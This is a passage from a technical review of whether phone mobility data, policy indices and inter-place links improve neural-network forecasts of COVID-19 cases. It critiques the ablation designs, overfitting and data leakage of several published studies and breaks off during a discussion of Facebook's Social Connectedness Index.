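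McDonald, Bien and colleagues (2021) note in *Can auxiliary indicators improve COVID-19 forecasting and hotspot prediction?* that even lagged correlations cannot show whether a covariate is useful, so they compare models with and without it. *Human Mobility in Epidemic Modeling*, a review by Lu, Feng and colleagues (2025), cites evidence that mobility predicts transmission better than web searches, population size or a city's GDP. This evidence ranks covariates against each other but does not show whether any of them adds predictive information beyond past cases.

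A common measure of the information a covariate adds is the logarithm of the ratio of the mean squared error without it to the mean squared error with it. The statistician John Geweke proposed this index, and *The relation between Granger causality and directed information theory* (2012) reviews it. The index is zero if the covariate leaves the error unchanged, and $\ln(100/85) \approx 0.16$ if the covariate cuts the error from 100 to 85.

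The value of a covariate also depends on what else the model receives, as Granger stressed. Suppose two phone companies each publish a measure of the same contact rate, with independent noise as variable as the rate itself. Either measure alone accounts for half of the rate's variance. Adding the other raises that to only two thirds, so whichever measure a test adds last will look much less useful than the first.

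Delussu, Tizzoni and Gauvin (2023), in *The limits of human mobility traces to predict the spread of COVID-19*, looked for added information without choosing a forecasting model. They used transfer entropy, which measures how much a second series reduces the uncertainty that remains once the target's own past is known:

$$T_{x \to y} = \mathcal{H}\big(y_t \mid y_{\text{past}}\big) - \mathcal{H}\big(y_t \mid y_{\text{past}},\, x_{t-l}\big)$$

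Here $\mathcal{H}$ is Shannon entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and $l$ is the lag. They subtracted the value that shuffled series produce by chance. The data covered more than 200 provinces of Austria, France, Italy and Spain from September 2020 to July 2021.

| Source series | Target | Provinces with significant added information, at the best lag |
|---|---|---|
| Past cases | deaths | 79% |
| Contact rate (two phone users in one place at one time) | cases | 35% |
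| Movement between map tiles within a province | cases | 27% |
| Movement within one map tile | cases | 11% |

In most provinces, mobility added no detectable information beyond past cases. The test used a significance threshold of 0.01 and only about 45 weekly values per province, so it could easily miss a modest effect. Where mobility did add significant information, it accounted for 4–6% of the uncertainty in the target. The best lag for cases was also six weeks, much longer than an infection usually takes to appear in the statistics. Some of the apparent information may therefore reflect the slow alternation of waves and restrictions.

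### What today's mobility can reveal about later cases

Suppose infections from contacts show up in case reports ten days later, after the infected person has developed symptoms, taken a test and received the result. Cases reported 28 days from now then depend partly on contacts over the next 18 days, which nobody has observed yet.

| Cases reported | Latest contacts that matter | Can mobility data cover them? |
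|---|---|---|
| in 7 days | 3 days ago | yes, if published within 3 days |
| in 14 days | 4 days from now | no |
| in 21 days | 11 days from now | no |
| in 28 days | 18 days from now | no |

Cases reported today reflect contacts made ten days ago, and cases reported in four weeks will reflect contacts made 18 days from now. Of the 28 days of contacts in between, mobility data can cover only the ten that have already passed, and publication delays reduce that number. In early 2021, Apple published its mobility data after two to four days and Google after seven to ten, according to *Reduction in mobility and COVID-19 transmission* (Nouvellet, Bhatia and colleagues, 2021). A forecaster could therefore see six to eight of the ten days with Apple's data and at most three with Google's.

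Mobility can still help at longer horizons if the change in behaviour lasts. In the compartmental model described earlier, with people infectious for five days on average, infections grow by about 4% a day when the reproduction number is 1.2 and shrink by about 2% a day when it is 0.9. Suppose contacts drop enough today to lower the reproduction number from 1.2 to 0.9, and the drop appears in mobility data at once. Reported cases keep growing for ten days and then shrink for eighteen, so after four weeks they are 1.04 times today's level. A forecast from past cases alone would put them at 3.1 times today's level, while one that used mobility and assumed that contacts stayed low would be right.

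If the drop were instead a one-week school holiday, cases after four weeks would be 2.0 times today's level. The forecast with mobility would still be 1.04 and the forecast without it 3.1, so their errors would be about the same size. At a one-week horizon, the two forecasts would be identical because cases one week ahead depend on contacts before the drop.

The longer the delay between a change in mobility and its effect on cases or transmission, the further ahead mobility data can inform a forecast, because more of the relevant contacts have already taken place. Ilin, Annan-Phan and colleagues (2021), in *Public mobility data enables COVID-19 forecasting and management*, limited their forecasts from mobility to ten days, which is towards the short end of the estimated delays. *Evaluating the policy of closing bars and restaurants in Cataluña* cites a US study in which distancing affected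 case growth after at least 9–12 days. In *Global and local mobility as a barometer for COVID-19 dynamics*, the delay between mobility and the reproduction number was around 14 days. *Public transit mobility as a leading indicator of COVID-19 transmission* found that lower transmission followed lower mobility by two to three weeks in 40 cities.

Policy data may have an advantage over mobility data from phones, because a reopening date announced two weeks ahead contains information about future contacts that current mobility data cannot provide.

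### The cost of extra inputs

A covariate that does contain new information can still raise the error, because the model has to estimate its weight from limited data. For a linear model with $d$ inputs, fitted by least squares to $n$ independent observations, the expected squared error of a new forecast is roughly

$$s^2\left(1 + \frac{d}{n}\right)$$

The noise variance $s^2$ is the error that would remain even with perfect weights. Each estimated weight is slightly off and adds about $s^2/n$.

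A model that uses the last four weekly case counts, fitted to 100 weeks of data from one city, has an expected error of 1.04 times the noise variance $s^2$. Adding six covariates, each with its last three weekly values, brings the number of inputs to 22 and the factor to 1.22. The larger model forecasts better only if the covariates cut the noise variance to less than $1.04/1.22 = 0.85$ of its old value, a fall of about 15%. This approximation slightly understates the larger model's relative error. For normally distributed inputs, the exact increase in the factor is $d/(n-d-1)$ instead of $d/n$, and the necessary fall is 19%.

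The error on the training data, by contrast, is about $s^2(1 - d/n)$, so it falls from $0.96\,s^2$ to $0.78\,s^2$ even if the eighteen new inputs are random numbers. Such inputs would lower the training error by 19% while raising the forecast error by 17%. Ashley, Granger and Schmalensee (1980), in *Advertising and Aggregate Consumption*, argued that tests of Granger's condition should rely mainly on forecasts for a later period not used in the fitting.

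Pooling data from many places makes extra inputs appear to add very little forecast error. McDonald and colleagues fitted linear models to 21 days of data from 306 US hospital regions, or 6,426 observations, and adding any one covariate increased the number of inputs from three to six. By the formula, the covariate only has to reduce the noise variance by 0.05% to offset the error from the extra inputs.

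But the observations are far from independent. Each daily value in that dataset is a seven-day average, so 21 days contain only three separate weeks. Regions also share waves. Suppose the errors in any two regions have a correlation of 0.3, and the covariate follows the same path everywhere, as a national lockdown nearly does. For estimating the covariate's weight, the 306 regions are then worth only

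$$\frac{306}{1 + 305 \times 0.3} \approx 3.3$$

independent regions. A covariate that rises in some regions while it falls in others suffers much less from these shared errors. Pooling therefore helps more with local mobility than with national policy.

Pooling can also give a covariate the same weight in places that need different ones. *County-level mobility and sociopolitical context in the spread of COVID-19* estimated the link between mobility and case growth separately for each US county in spring 2020. The link was positive in only 66.8% of counties, and in 69.2% of those where it was statistically significant.

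In *It's complicated*, Jewell, Futoma and colleagues (2021) measured how much such averaging reduces the variance explained by a regression model of infection growth in 2,951 US counties. A single constant effect of mobility accounted for 16% of the variance. When the effect could differ between metropolitan areas and between four 13-week periods, the share rose to 26% overall and from 19% to 40% in the Northeast. Letting the effect change every month produced large swings that Jewell and colleagues attributed to overfitting. When they entered retail and workplace visits separately, the model associated more retail visits with slower spread, because the two series were too similar for it to separate their effects.

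The formula assumes freely fitted weights, without early stopping or dropout, so it does not apply directly to recurrent networks, though its general lesson does. Gade and Rodu (2023) warn in *Nonlinear Permuted Granger Causality* that wide or deep neural networks can fit relationships that exist only in the training data, and so tend to link unrelated series. Aiken and colleagues suspected a similar problem in their influenza network.

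Networks can also learn nonlinear relationships that linear models miss. In simulations for *Beyond RMSE and Granger Gain*, Velichko (2026) made one series depend on another through various nonlinear functions. LightGBM, a method based on decision trees, detected this dependence, while a linear model did not. A covariate that doesn't improve a linear model might still help an LSTM if there is enough data to learn the relationship.

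### From policy to mobility, contacts and cases

A restriction affects case counts through several steps. It changes how much people move, which changes how often they meet, which changes how many become infected, and some of the infected later appear in the statistics. The reproduction number shows what can go wrong along the way. Split the transmission rate $\beta$ into the number of contacts per day, $c$, and the chance $q$ that a contact passes on the virus:

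$$R_t = \frac{c\,q}{\gamma} \cdot \frac{S}{N}$$

Mobility data at best measure $c$. If people meet 50% more often but masks cut $q$ by a third, $R_t$ does not change. A more transmissible variant raises $q$, while vaccination and past infection lower $S/N$, the susceptible share of the population. These changes may not appear in phone data.

Each step from policy to case growth also loses information. Suppose the correlation is 0.8 between policy and mobility, 0.7 between mobility and contacts, and 0.7 between contacts and case growth. If each step depends only on the one before, the correlation between policy and case growth is about 0.39, and policy accounts for 15% of the variance in case growth. If the correlation between mobility and contacts weakens to 0.4, that share falls to 5%.

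Mobility did not closely follow policy even at the start of the pandemic. *Public transit mobility as a leading indicator of COVID-19 transmission* reports that use of public transport in 40 cities fell by 90% during March 2020, and that in most of them the fall began before any official measures. A network with up-to-date mobility data would have gained little from the policy index at that point.

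Movement is also an incomplete measure of contact. *Analyzing the demographic, spatial, and temporal factors influencing social contact patterns* notes that phone data do not show which age groups meet, for how long or in what setting. A commuter on a full train and one alone in a car may look much the same in these data. This could explain why contact rates did better than movement in Delussu and colleagues' test.

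Different mobility measures also diverged. Jewell and colleagues compared SafeGraph's share of people who stayed at home all day with Google's six mobility categories. The measures moved together in spring 2020, when nearly everybody stayed at home, but the correlations weakened from May to October.

Early in the pandemic, mobility was strongly linked to cases. *Impacts of social distancing policies on mobility and COVID-19 case growth* found that a 5% fall in time away from home was associated with 9.2% fewer new cases two weeks later in US counties. Masks may explain part of that early link, because the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention began recommending them on 4 April 2020, when mobility was falling sharply. Over the following four weeks, Jewell and colleagues' model explained about 10% more of the variance when it also included mask use.

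Nouvellet and colleagues followed the link over time in 52 countries. They inferred transmission from deaths and related it to mobility by

$$\log R_t = \log R_0 - b\,(1 - m_t)$$

where $m_t$ is mobility as a share of its normal level, $R_0$ is the reproduction number at normal mobility, and $b$ is the strength of the link. In 42 countries, the model fitted clearly better if $R_0$ and $b$ could change once during 2020. In these countries, mobility typically accounted for 74% of the variation in transmission before the change and 30% after it.

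In the United Kingdom, mobility initially had to fall by 43% to stop the epidemic from growing, but later a fall of 18% was enough. A model that had learned only the first relationship would predict growth after a 30% fall, even though cases would shrink under the second. Nouvellet and colleagues attribute the shift to other distancing behaviour. *Decoupling between SARS-CoV-2 transmissibility and population mobility associated with increasing immunity* links a similar change in South America to vaccination and infection. A 2025 review, *Mobile phone data analyses for public health research*, also describes how the relationship between mobility and transmission gradually weakened after the first stay-at-home orders ended.

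These studies measure how well mobility accounts for past transmission, so they do not show how much it would add to a forecast. A forecasting model that uses recent case counts can partly account for masks, immunity and variants, because the counts reflect their current effect. The model can estimate the current growth rate from the counts and adjust it using only the latest change in mobility. It still needs an estimate of $b$, how strongly transmission responds to such a change, and $b$ also shifted.

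### What a fair test requires

An ablation trains the same model with and without the covariate and compares the errors. Everything else has to match, including the input window, the tuning effort and the places in the test. If a researcher compares an LSTM with mobility data to a classical model without them, a gain from the architecture can be mistaken for a gain from mobility. A similar error arises if mobility data exist only for large counties, where counts are less noisy, and the model without mobility has to forecast small ones too. The model without the covariate also needs its own training run. Blanking out an input in a trained network exaggerates the input's value, because the network has learned to rely on it.

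**Repeated random starts.** A neural network begins training with random weights and ends up with a slightly different error each time. If that error has a standard deviation of 4% between runs, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 5.7%, so an apparent gain of 5% could easily be luck. Averaging ten runs of each version reduces the standard deviation of the difference to 1.8%. The risk of mistaking luck for a real gain grows with the number of covariates tried. If a researcher tests ten useless covariates with a single run each, the best will on average beat a typical run by about 6%, and it may end up in the published model.

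**Rolling forecast dates.** More random starts do not help if all the forecasts concern the same wave. In a rolling test, the researcher trains the model on data up to one date, forecasts, moves the date forward and repeats. McDonald and colleagues did this for every day from 9 June to 31 December 2020. Their longest forecast horizon was three weeks, and the 206 dates cover only about ten separate periods of that length. *Global and local mobility as a barometer for COVID-19 dynamics* tested its forecasts on one fortnight, from 19 April to 2 May 2020, when the link between mobility and transmission was still strong. Testing only on such a period could lead researchers to conclude wrongly that mobility helps in general.

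Splitting the data at random is worse because neighbouring time windows overlap, so nearly the same examples appear in training and testing. The network can then use population density to identify a county and reproduce the size of its wave from the training data. The researcher would wrongly conclude that density helps to forecast new waves.

The test should use vintage data, meaning the numbers that were available on each forecast date. Medical insurance claims, one of the sources that McDonald and colleagues studied, appear after three to five days and then change for weeks as late claims come in. Their survey data appear after two days and rarely change. Final data make the claims look more useful than they were at the time, so a researcher may choose them over a survey that would have worked better. Using final data made McDonald and colleagues' forecasts look up to 10% more accurate.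 Final data can also make covariates look less useful, because final case counts no longer contain the reporting errors that a good covariate might have helped to correct.

A fair test gives the model only covariate data that were available on the forecast date. Leakage is most serious when the model receives the actual mobility of the weeks it forecasts. In the school holiday example, the model would receive data showing that contacts recover after a week, and would forecast cases correctly. The researcher would conclude that mobility improves four-week forecasts, but the test would only have confirmed that contacts affect cases. Other leaks can be harder to spot. A centred seven-day average includes three days after the date it describes. Choosing covariates by their results on the test dates also leaks information. For each country, the South American study used the best-fitting of the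 20 possible combinations of three of Google's six mobility categories. That is reasonable for describing the past, but a forecaster would have to choose before the forecast date.

A model with an added covariate should be compared with a well-built model that uses only past cases. Beating the persistence baseline does not show that the covariate helped, because almost any trained model can do that when cases are rising steadily. If the model without mobility uses only the latest count, adding mobility may help only because it reveals a change in trend that the two previous weeks' counts would also have shown. McDonald and colleagues' linear model, which used the current case rate and the rates one and two weeks earlier, performed about as well as leading models in the Forecast Hub, so it is a demanding baseline.

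Extra inputs can change a model's error even when they contain no information. Noise can mildly restrain the other weights and improve the forecasts, or it can make overfitting worse. A placebo covariate separates these effects from the value of the real data. Gade and Rodu create one by shuffling the covariates in time, keeping values from the same moment together, and compare the resulting error with the error from the original order. Both versions have the same number of inputs, whereas removing the covariate would change that number. Gade and Rodu developed the method for feed-forward networks, but it would work for an LSTM if the researcher shuffled whole input windows.

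In *Supplementary Information for Can Auxiliary Indicators Improve COVID-19 Forecasting and Hotspot Prediction?*, McDonald, Bien and colleagues replaced each covariate's current value and its two earlier values with the three values from a randomly chosen place and day. The substituted values brought essentially no improvement. Without such a placebo, a researcher might credit mobility with a benefit that any noise would have brought. A researcher could also overlook an informative covariate if the extra weights hide its value.

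For pooled networks, a fully shuffled covariate is a weak placebo. Shuffling breaks the covariate's link to both date and place, so real mobility data might give lower error only because they help the network identify a national wave. Swapping mobility data between counties on the same date preserves the national pattern. If the real data do no better than the swapped data, local movement has not improved the forecasts.

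## Mobility levels as inputs to neural forecasters: comparisons with and without them

Most neural forecasters that use mobility levels rely on data that Google, Apple and SafeGraph released during the COVID-19 pandemic. A few researchers have trained the same network with and without such data. Their results range from a 24% lower error in forecasting cases to no gain, and the clearest gain comes from a test of only four weeks.

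### What the three companies measured

Google counted visits to five kinds of place, such as workplaces and transit stations, and measured the time people spent at home. It used data from phones whose owners had switched on location history, and compared each day with the same day of the week in January and early February 2020. Apple counted requests for directions in its Maps app and compared each day's count with that of Monday 13 January 2020.

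The choice of reference day affects what a network has to learn. If people normally request 30% fewer routes on Sundays than on Mondays, Apple's index is 70 on an ordinary Sunday, while Google's figure is zero. A network trained on Apple's daily values must learn to ignore this weekly pattern, unless the modeller averages it out first.

Nikparvar and colleagues used SafeGraph visit data that covered only the top 5,500 national brands, so it excluded visits to independent restaurants, most offices and friends' homes.

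All three companies' data left out people without smartphones, and Apple's also left out Android users and people who did not need directions. Small places often have no data because the companies withheld values based on too few people. Hssayeni, Chala and colleagues (2021), in *The forecast of COVID-19 spread risk at the county level*, found no Apple data for 1,075 counties, about a third of US counties. These gaps matter if officials use the forecasts to allocate beds or vaccines. *Fairness Correction in COVID-19 Predictive Models Using Demographic Optimization* treats bias in mobility data as a problem for these decisions.

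None of the three sources is still available as it was during the pandemic. Apple stopped publishing its data in April 2022 and Google in October 2022, although Google left its old figures online. SafeGraph has ended the free access it gave researchers through a COVID-19 consortium. A forecaster facing a new epidemic would have to buy similar data or persuade a phone company to share them. A network trained on the old data would also need retraining, because a new provider would count different trips by different people.

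### LSTMs in the United States and Japan

The recurrent-network result most favourable to mobility data comes from Nikparvar and colleagues' LSTM for US counties. They trained one version on cases and deaths and another on cases, deaths and SafeGraph visits, then forecast the four weeks up to 12 September 2020. Adding visits cut the RMSE for weekly cases by 24%, from 224.28 to 169.84. They trained each version ten times with different random splits of the training data, and the version with visits had a lower median error and varied less between runs. The version with visits also did better when they trained on only a fraction of the counties.

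When Nikparvar and colleagues added visits, the RMSE for deaths rose from 3.44 to 4.09, a difference they describe as not significant. The three-week input window may be too short for forecasting deaths.

The comparison's basic design is right, but the 24% fall in RMSE is hard to generalise. All ten runs forecast the same four weeks, so they show how much the result depends on the training split but not how it would change in another month. A few large counties may also have produced the fall. If weekly forecast errors in twenty large counties had shrunk from 2,500 cases to 1,700, that alone would account for the whole gain, even with no change in the other 3,000 or so counties.

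The two versions also differ in their training task, because the version that receives visits has to forecast them too. Forecasting an extra target can improve a network by discouraging it from fitting quirks of the case counts, so part of the gain might come from the added task. A third version that received visits but did not forecast them would have separated the two effects.

Nikparvar and colleagues also chose SafeGraph visits over many other covariates, including Google's measure of time spent at work, because the visits gave the lowest RMSE. Choosing this way favours whichever covariate happens to suit the data at hand. Even so, the Forecast Hub ensemble did slightly better than their model, with an RMSE of 159.92. The ensemble's teams had forecast in real time, without later corrections to the counts.

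A longer test found almost no benefit from mobility data. Hssayeni and colleagues used data from 531 densely populated US counties to build an LSTM that forecast total new cases over the next two weeks. Its inputs included daily cases, deaths and recoveries, Apple's driving data, and static covariates such as population density and age structure. They trained it on 424 counties through July 2020, used the other 107 over the same months to choose the network's size, and tested it on all 531 from August 2020 to January 2021, updating it weekly.

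| Data | MAE without mobility | MAE with mobility | Correlation without | Correlation with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training counties, to July 2020 | 182.14 | 169.62 | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| Validation counties, to July 2020 | 150.91 | 145.96 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| All counties, from August 2020 | 596.66 | 605.40 | 0.82 | 0.83 |

Adding mobility raised the correlation between forecast and actual cases by 0.10 in the first two rows but by only 0.01 in the test, where it also raised the MAE by 1.5%. The correlation is less useful than the MAE here because it ignores errors of scale. For example, a model that always forecasts half the true number of cases has a perfect correlation of 1.

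Hssayeni and colleagues suggest that mobility mattered more early in the pandemic, before people learned to protect themselves with masks and other measures. This fits Nouvellet and colleagues' finding that the link between mobility and transmission weakened in most countries. But overfitting could produce much the same pattern, because the network was validated on new counties over the same dates it was trained on. Since mobility collapsed nearly everywhere in late March 2020 and recovered over the following months, the network could use the driving data to infer the approximate date and reproduce the national course of the first wave. This would improve its forecasts for the validation counties but would not help from August onwards.

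Nikparvar and colleagues' data suggest the same danger. They observed that most counties followed the same mobility pattern, but their case and death counts went in different directions. Neither study swapped mobility data between counties as a placebo.

The two LSTMs used different mobility data and scores, so their results do not strictly contradict each other. Driving directions might be a worse measure of contact than visits to shops. Hssayeni and colleagues' network also had the static covariates, although these could hardly replace a series that changes over time. Their test deserves more weight because it covers 161 days, including the large winter wave, while the other covers four weeks. However, they report neither results from repeated random starts nor the error of a persistence baseline. The only model they compared with their network, a method based on decision trees, had an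 MAE of 883.9.

*One-Year Lesson* (Rashed and Hirata, 2021) called mobility a dominant factor in estimating new cases in Japan. Its LSTM took seven days of cases, mobility, temperature and humidity in each prefecture as input. The mobility data came mainly from NTT DoCoMo, a phone company with about 37% of the market, and measured how far the number of phones connecting around major stations and other busy spots had fallen from pre-pandemic levels. Over seven forecast periods of 28 days between November 2020 and January 2021, the average relative error was about 16–23% in Tokyo, Aichi and Osaka.

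They then removed the weather data. The error fell slightly in Tokyo, from 22.6% to 21.9%, but the full model did better in Aichi and Osaka. They also removed parts of the network, with little effect. They did not report a version without mobility, so the experiment cannot show how much mobility data added to forecasts based on past cases.

Rashed and Hirata's model clearly beat Google Cloud's published forecasts for Japan, which came from a compartmental model like that of Arık and colleagues. Mobility data can't explain this advantage, since Google's model used them too. The comparison may also be unfair. The LSTM forecasts only cases, one day at a time, so from the second day onwards it needs mobility and weather values from within the forecast period. The mobility data Rashed and Hirata describe run to the last day of the test. If the network used them, it relied on information that wasn't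 available when Google made its forecasts.

A follow-up, *Infectivity Upsurge by COVID-19 Viral Variants in Japan*, extended the mobility data from major stations to all the types of place in Google's reports, and lengthened both the input window and the forecast to 14 days. The more detailed data were expected to improve accuracy, which is reasonable, although Jewell and colleagues had trouble telling even two such series apart in the regression described earlier.

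### Transformers with workplace and hospital data

The most careful comparison concerns transformers. In *Enhancing Epidemic Forecasting*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025) used 12 days of data to forecast daily COVID-19 cases for the next 12 days, separately for 28 European countries (the EU members and Norway) and for 49 US regions (the mainland states and Washington, D.C.). Their only mobility series was Google's measure of workplace visits, because the other categories had too many gaps. They trained every model five times from different random starts.

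They compared four sets of inputs:

- cases alone;
- cases and workplace mobility;
- cases, deaths and hospital admissions;
- all four series.

Adding mobility data to case data significantly improved accuracy in only one of the four tests, the RMSE in Europe. Since the MAE there did not improve significantly, mobility data may have prevented a few large errors without making the typical forecast better, though one significant result in four could also be due to chance.

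Data on deaths and hospital admissions, by contrast, significantly lowered both scores in both regions. Once the transformers had these data, adding mobility did not significantly lower the MAE in either region.

Guo and colleagues conclude that a network can extract mobility information from hospital and death data, but their experiment does not establish this. A simpler explanation is that deaths and admissions are further measurements of the same epidemic. Case counts depend on how many people get tested, and by 2022 many people tested themselves at home or not at all. Admissions were less affected, so they could show whether a rise in reported cases was real. They could do this even if they contained no information about people's movements.

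Some European countries reported hospital admissions only once a week, and Guo and colleagues filled in the missing days. If they interpolated between weekly values, some inputs would have contained information from after the forecast date. But the same improvement appeared in the US, where hospitals reported daily, so this leakage is unlikely to explain all of it.

The non-significant result for mobility also doesn't prove that mobility data makes no difference, because five runs can reveal only fairly large gains. If a model's error varied by 4% between runs, as in the earlier example, the gap between two sets of five runs would have to be nearly 5% to be significant. A gain of 2% or 3% could easily be missed, although it would not matter much to a hospital planner.

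The test period is a bigger problem. It ran from 2 July to 15 November 2022, when most restrictions had ended and most people had some immunity from vaccination or infection. Workplace visits in those months depended largely on summer holidays and working from home. Google published its last figures in mid-October, so the final month of the mobility series was presumably filled in. The experiment is good evidence that workplace visits were of little use to a transformer in late 2022, but much weaker evidence about 2020, when offices closed within days and reopened over months.

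Guo and colleagues also tried to account for movement without mobility data. They added a graph layer to the transformer to mix in values from linked places. In one version the links depended on distance, in another the network learned them from the data, and a third used both. The models took cases, deaths and admissions as inputs and forecast 3 to 36 days ahead.

Averaged over all the tests, distance-based links lowered the MAE by 0.04% and learned links lowered it by 0.22%, while using both raised it by 3.21%. None of these differences was significant. In the longest forecasts, learned links lowered the MAE by 1.2%, but that was well within chance variation.

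The learned links captured something about movement, as they changed in Europe when several countries imposed lockdowns at the same time. Yet the forecasts hardly improved, which suggests that a network can represent a change in movement without becoming more accurate, perhaps because the case counts already reflect most of the effect. The lockdowns fell mostly within the training period, so this change does not show that the network would detect a new lockdown. Members of the same group later studied movement between places again in *MiCA*.

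### Nine mobility series in N-BEATS

Nazir, Shorfuzzaman and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion in *Forecasting COVID-19 new cases using NBEATS deep learning and mobility data*. N-BEATS is a chain of blocks made of ordinary layers, not a recurrent network. Each block reconstructs part of its input series, subtracts it and passes the remainder to the next block. Each block also makes a partial forecast, and the final forecast is the sum of these.

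Nazir and colleagues trained the network on daily cases in the US, the UK, Brazil and Russia, either alone or with nine mobility series, three from Apple and six from Google. They concluded that mobility data "provide substantial value" for forecasting new cases.

Their detailed results give much weaker support. For each country they report errors for 13 settings of the time step, from 3 to 15, which seems to mean the number of days in the input window. They cover two periods, March to December 2020 and February 2020 to March 2022, and split each into training and test data in two ways. One way used the first 70% of days for training and the rest for testing. The other cut the period into two blocks and divided each block into a training half and a test half.

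Mobility lowered the RMSE in 57 of 104 comparisons with the single split, but in only 17 of 104 with two blocks. For the longer period, the median RMSE over the 13 settings was as follows:

| Country | Single split, without mobility | Single split, with mobility | Two blocks, without mobility | Two blocks, with mobility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US | 106,936 | 93,615 | 19,097 | 31,054 |
| UK | 12,108 | 12,480 | 5,961 | 7,405 |
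| Brazil | 28,324 | 28,257 | 3,530 | 6,119 |
| Russia | 6,166 | 5,667 | 2,287 | 2,417 |

The US results favor mobility most, with a median error 12% lower in the single split when mobility is included. The mean error over the 13 settings is 82% lower, because one setting without mobility had an RMSE of 5.7 million daily cases. That is several times the highest number the country ever reported in a day, so at least one training run must have failed badly. A forecaster would have spotted such a failure and retrained the network, so the median is the better guide.

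Mobility also showed no advantage when each version used its best setting. In the single split, the best result with mobility beat the best result without it in four of eight cases, each case being one country in one period. Nazir and colleagues repeated every experiment five times and averaged the errors, but did not test whether the differences were significant.

The two-block results, which are less favourable to mobility than those from the single split, may not be reliable. For the UK in 2020, the version without mobility had an RMSE of 97 cases a day at its best setting. According to the totals that Nazir and colleagues list, the UK confirmed about 34,500 cases a day between early December and early January. Random variation alone would shift that daily count by around 190, so no genuine forecast of those weeks could have an error as low as 97. Either the score leaves out the busiest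 weeks, or the network was trained on some of the test data. In the second case, the network could have reproduced those data without any help from mobility, and the nine extra inputs could only have made its predictions worse. The single split is therefore the fairer test, and it shows little difference between the versions with and without mobility.

The models with and without mobility data would be expected to perform about equally if the benefit of the new information roughly offset the difficulty of fitting the extra weights. Nazir and colleagues trained on one country at a time, so the network had at most about 530 days of training data. The nine mobility series overlap heavily, since people who stay away from offices also drive less and take fewer trips. National averages also hide local differences. A drop in movement in New York and a rise in Texas can cancel out, although each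 would affect cases in its own state. Mobility data would have been more likely to improve accuracy if the network had been trained on many regions with only one or two mobility series for each.

Nazir and colleagues' comparison of N-BEATS with an LSTM can't show which network is more accurate. They took the LSTM's errors from an earlier study and found that N-BEATS did far better, with or without mobility data. But the LSTM's errors for the US range from 3 to 5 million cases, and the country had about 212,000 new cases a day in December 2020. The LSTM's errors are therefore almost certainly for cumulative totals, while those of N-BEATS are for daily cases.

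They left out ARIMA, a standard statistical model, on the grounds that a linear method cannot follow such volatile data. The omission does not affect the comparison between the two versions of N-BEATS, and ARIMA did worst of all the models in Guo and colleagues' tests. But without ARIMA or a persistence baseline, readers cannot tell whether an error of 93,615 daily cases is good. If repeating last week's count gave a better forecast than either version, a small difference between them would not matter in practice.

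The description of the network is also inconsistent, so the experiment would be hard to repeat exactly. Nazir and colleagues give layer widths of 256 in one place and 512 in another, and training runs of both 100 and 200 passes through the data. They also list a fixed input window of 30 days, which does not fit the settings from 3 to 15.

### Whether timing explains the differences

If the results are mixed because mobility's link to transmission weakened, mobility data should have helped neural forecasters early on and later stopped helping. The dates loosely fit this. Nikparvar and colleagues found a gain in late summer 2020, Hssayeni and colleagues found none over the following winter, and Guo and colleagues found almost none in 2022.

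With the single split, Nazir and colleagues found that mobility lowered the error in 28 of 52 comparisons when they tested on the last months of 2020, and in 29 of 52 when they tested on August 2021 to March 2022. This does not fit a continuing decline in the value of mobility. However, both tests came after the first wave, so much of the decline may already have happened.

Mobility was probably most informative in March and April 2020, when it changed abruptly and few people wore masks or had immunity. But a neural network could not have learned the relationship between mobility and cases by then, because there were only a few weeks of data. Guo and colleagues warn that their transformer needs roughly 300 training samples and could not forecast accurately from the first month of cases alone. By the time such a network has enough data, people's behaviour may have changed so much that what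 it learned about mobility no longer holds.

Pooling data from many places lets forecasting start sooner, which is why the county LSTMs could start in August 2020. To forecast a first wave, a modeller would have to train on places where the epidemic arrived early and test on places where it arrived later. Hssayeni and colleagues came closest to such a test in their validation, where mobility data lowered the MAE by 3% in counties left out of training. That figure is probably too favourable, because the network had been trained on data from other counties for the same dates.

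## Links between places as inputs: travel flows and social ties

A town's mobility level doesn't indicate whether there is an outbreak in the next town. Several forecasters have therefore given their models counts from other places, weighted by how strongly travel or friendship connects them. In the clearest test of a recurrent network, including hospital admissions from socially connected states as an input lowered the error by 16%, but adding case counts from the same states nearly doubled the error.

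### Why an outbreak elsewhere can be news

Local history is least useful when local cases are few. Take two cities of equal size, $i$ and $j$, and suppose that a share $m$ of the contacts of people in city $i$ are with people from city $j$. With a reproduction number $R$, the next round of infections in city $i$ is roughly

$$I_i^{\text{next}} = R\,\big[(1-m)\,I_i + m\,I_j\big]$$

Suppose $R$ is 1.2, $m$ is 2%, city $i$ has 10 infected people and city $j$ has 1,000. City $i$ will then have about 36 infections in the next round, but a forecast based only on its own history would give 12. If city $i$ has 500 infected people and city $j$ still has 1,000, the next round brings 612 infections and the forecast without the link gives 600, so the link makes little difference.

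Links can also help later if the same wave reaches places at different times. In their forecasts of 3 January 2022, Wang and colleagues saw admissions already falling in eastern US states while California and Texas were still approaching their peaks. The eastern data could help a model forecast the peaks in California and Texas even if nobody travelled there from the eastern states. An improvement in accuracy from adding other places' counts therefore does not prove that infections spread along the links.

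To turn a network into a covariate, a modeller can take a weighted average of incidence in the linked places:

$$n_{i,t} = \sum_{j \neq i} w_{ij}\, y_{j,t}, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{a_{ij}}{\sum_{h \neq i} a_{ih}}$$

Here $a_{ij}$ is the strength of the link, such as the number of trips from $j$ to $i$. If a town has three links with strengths of 60, 30 and 10, and the linked places have 2, 5 and 20 cases per 10,000 people, then $n$ is 1.2 + 1.5 + 2 = 4.7. If the case rate in the last place doubles to 40, $n$ rises to 6.7.

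This formula keeps the number of inputs small. Giving each state the other 50 admission series separately would add 51,200 weights to the first layer of Wang and colleagues' network. The drawback is that the modeller fixes the relative importance of the links before training.

### Friendship ties in two LSTMs

Facebook's Social Connectedness Index measures how likely two users in different places are to be friends. If $F_{ij}$ is the number of friendships between places $i$ and $j$, and $U_i$ and $U_j$ are their numbers of users, the index is proportional to

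$$a_{ij} = \frac{F_{ij}}{U_i\,U_j}$$

Facebook updates the index once a year, so any day-to-day change in the weighted average comes from the disease data. Travel bans do not affect the weights. But the index is free, covers more than 200 countries and territories, and has remained available longer than the mobility data that phone companies released during the pandemic. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier study with tree-based models in which the index predicted cases slightly better than SafeGraph's mobility data.

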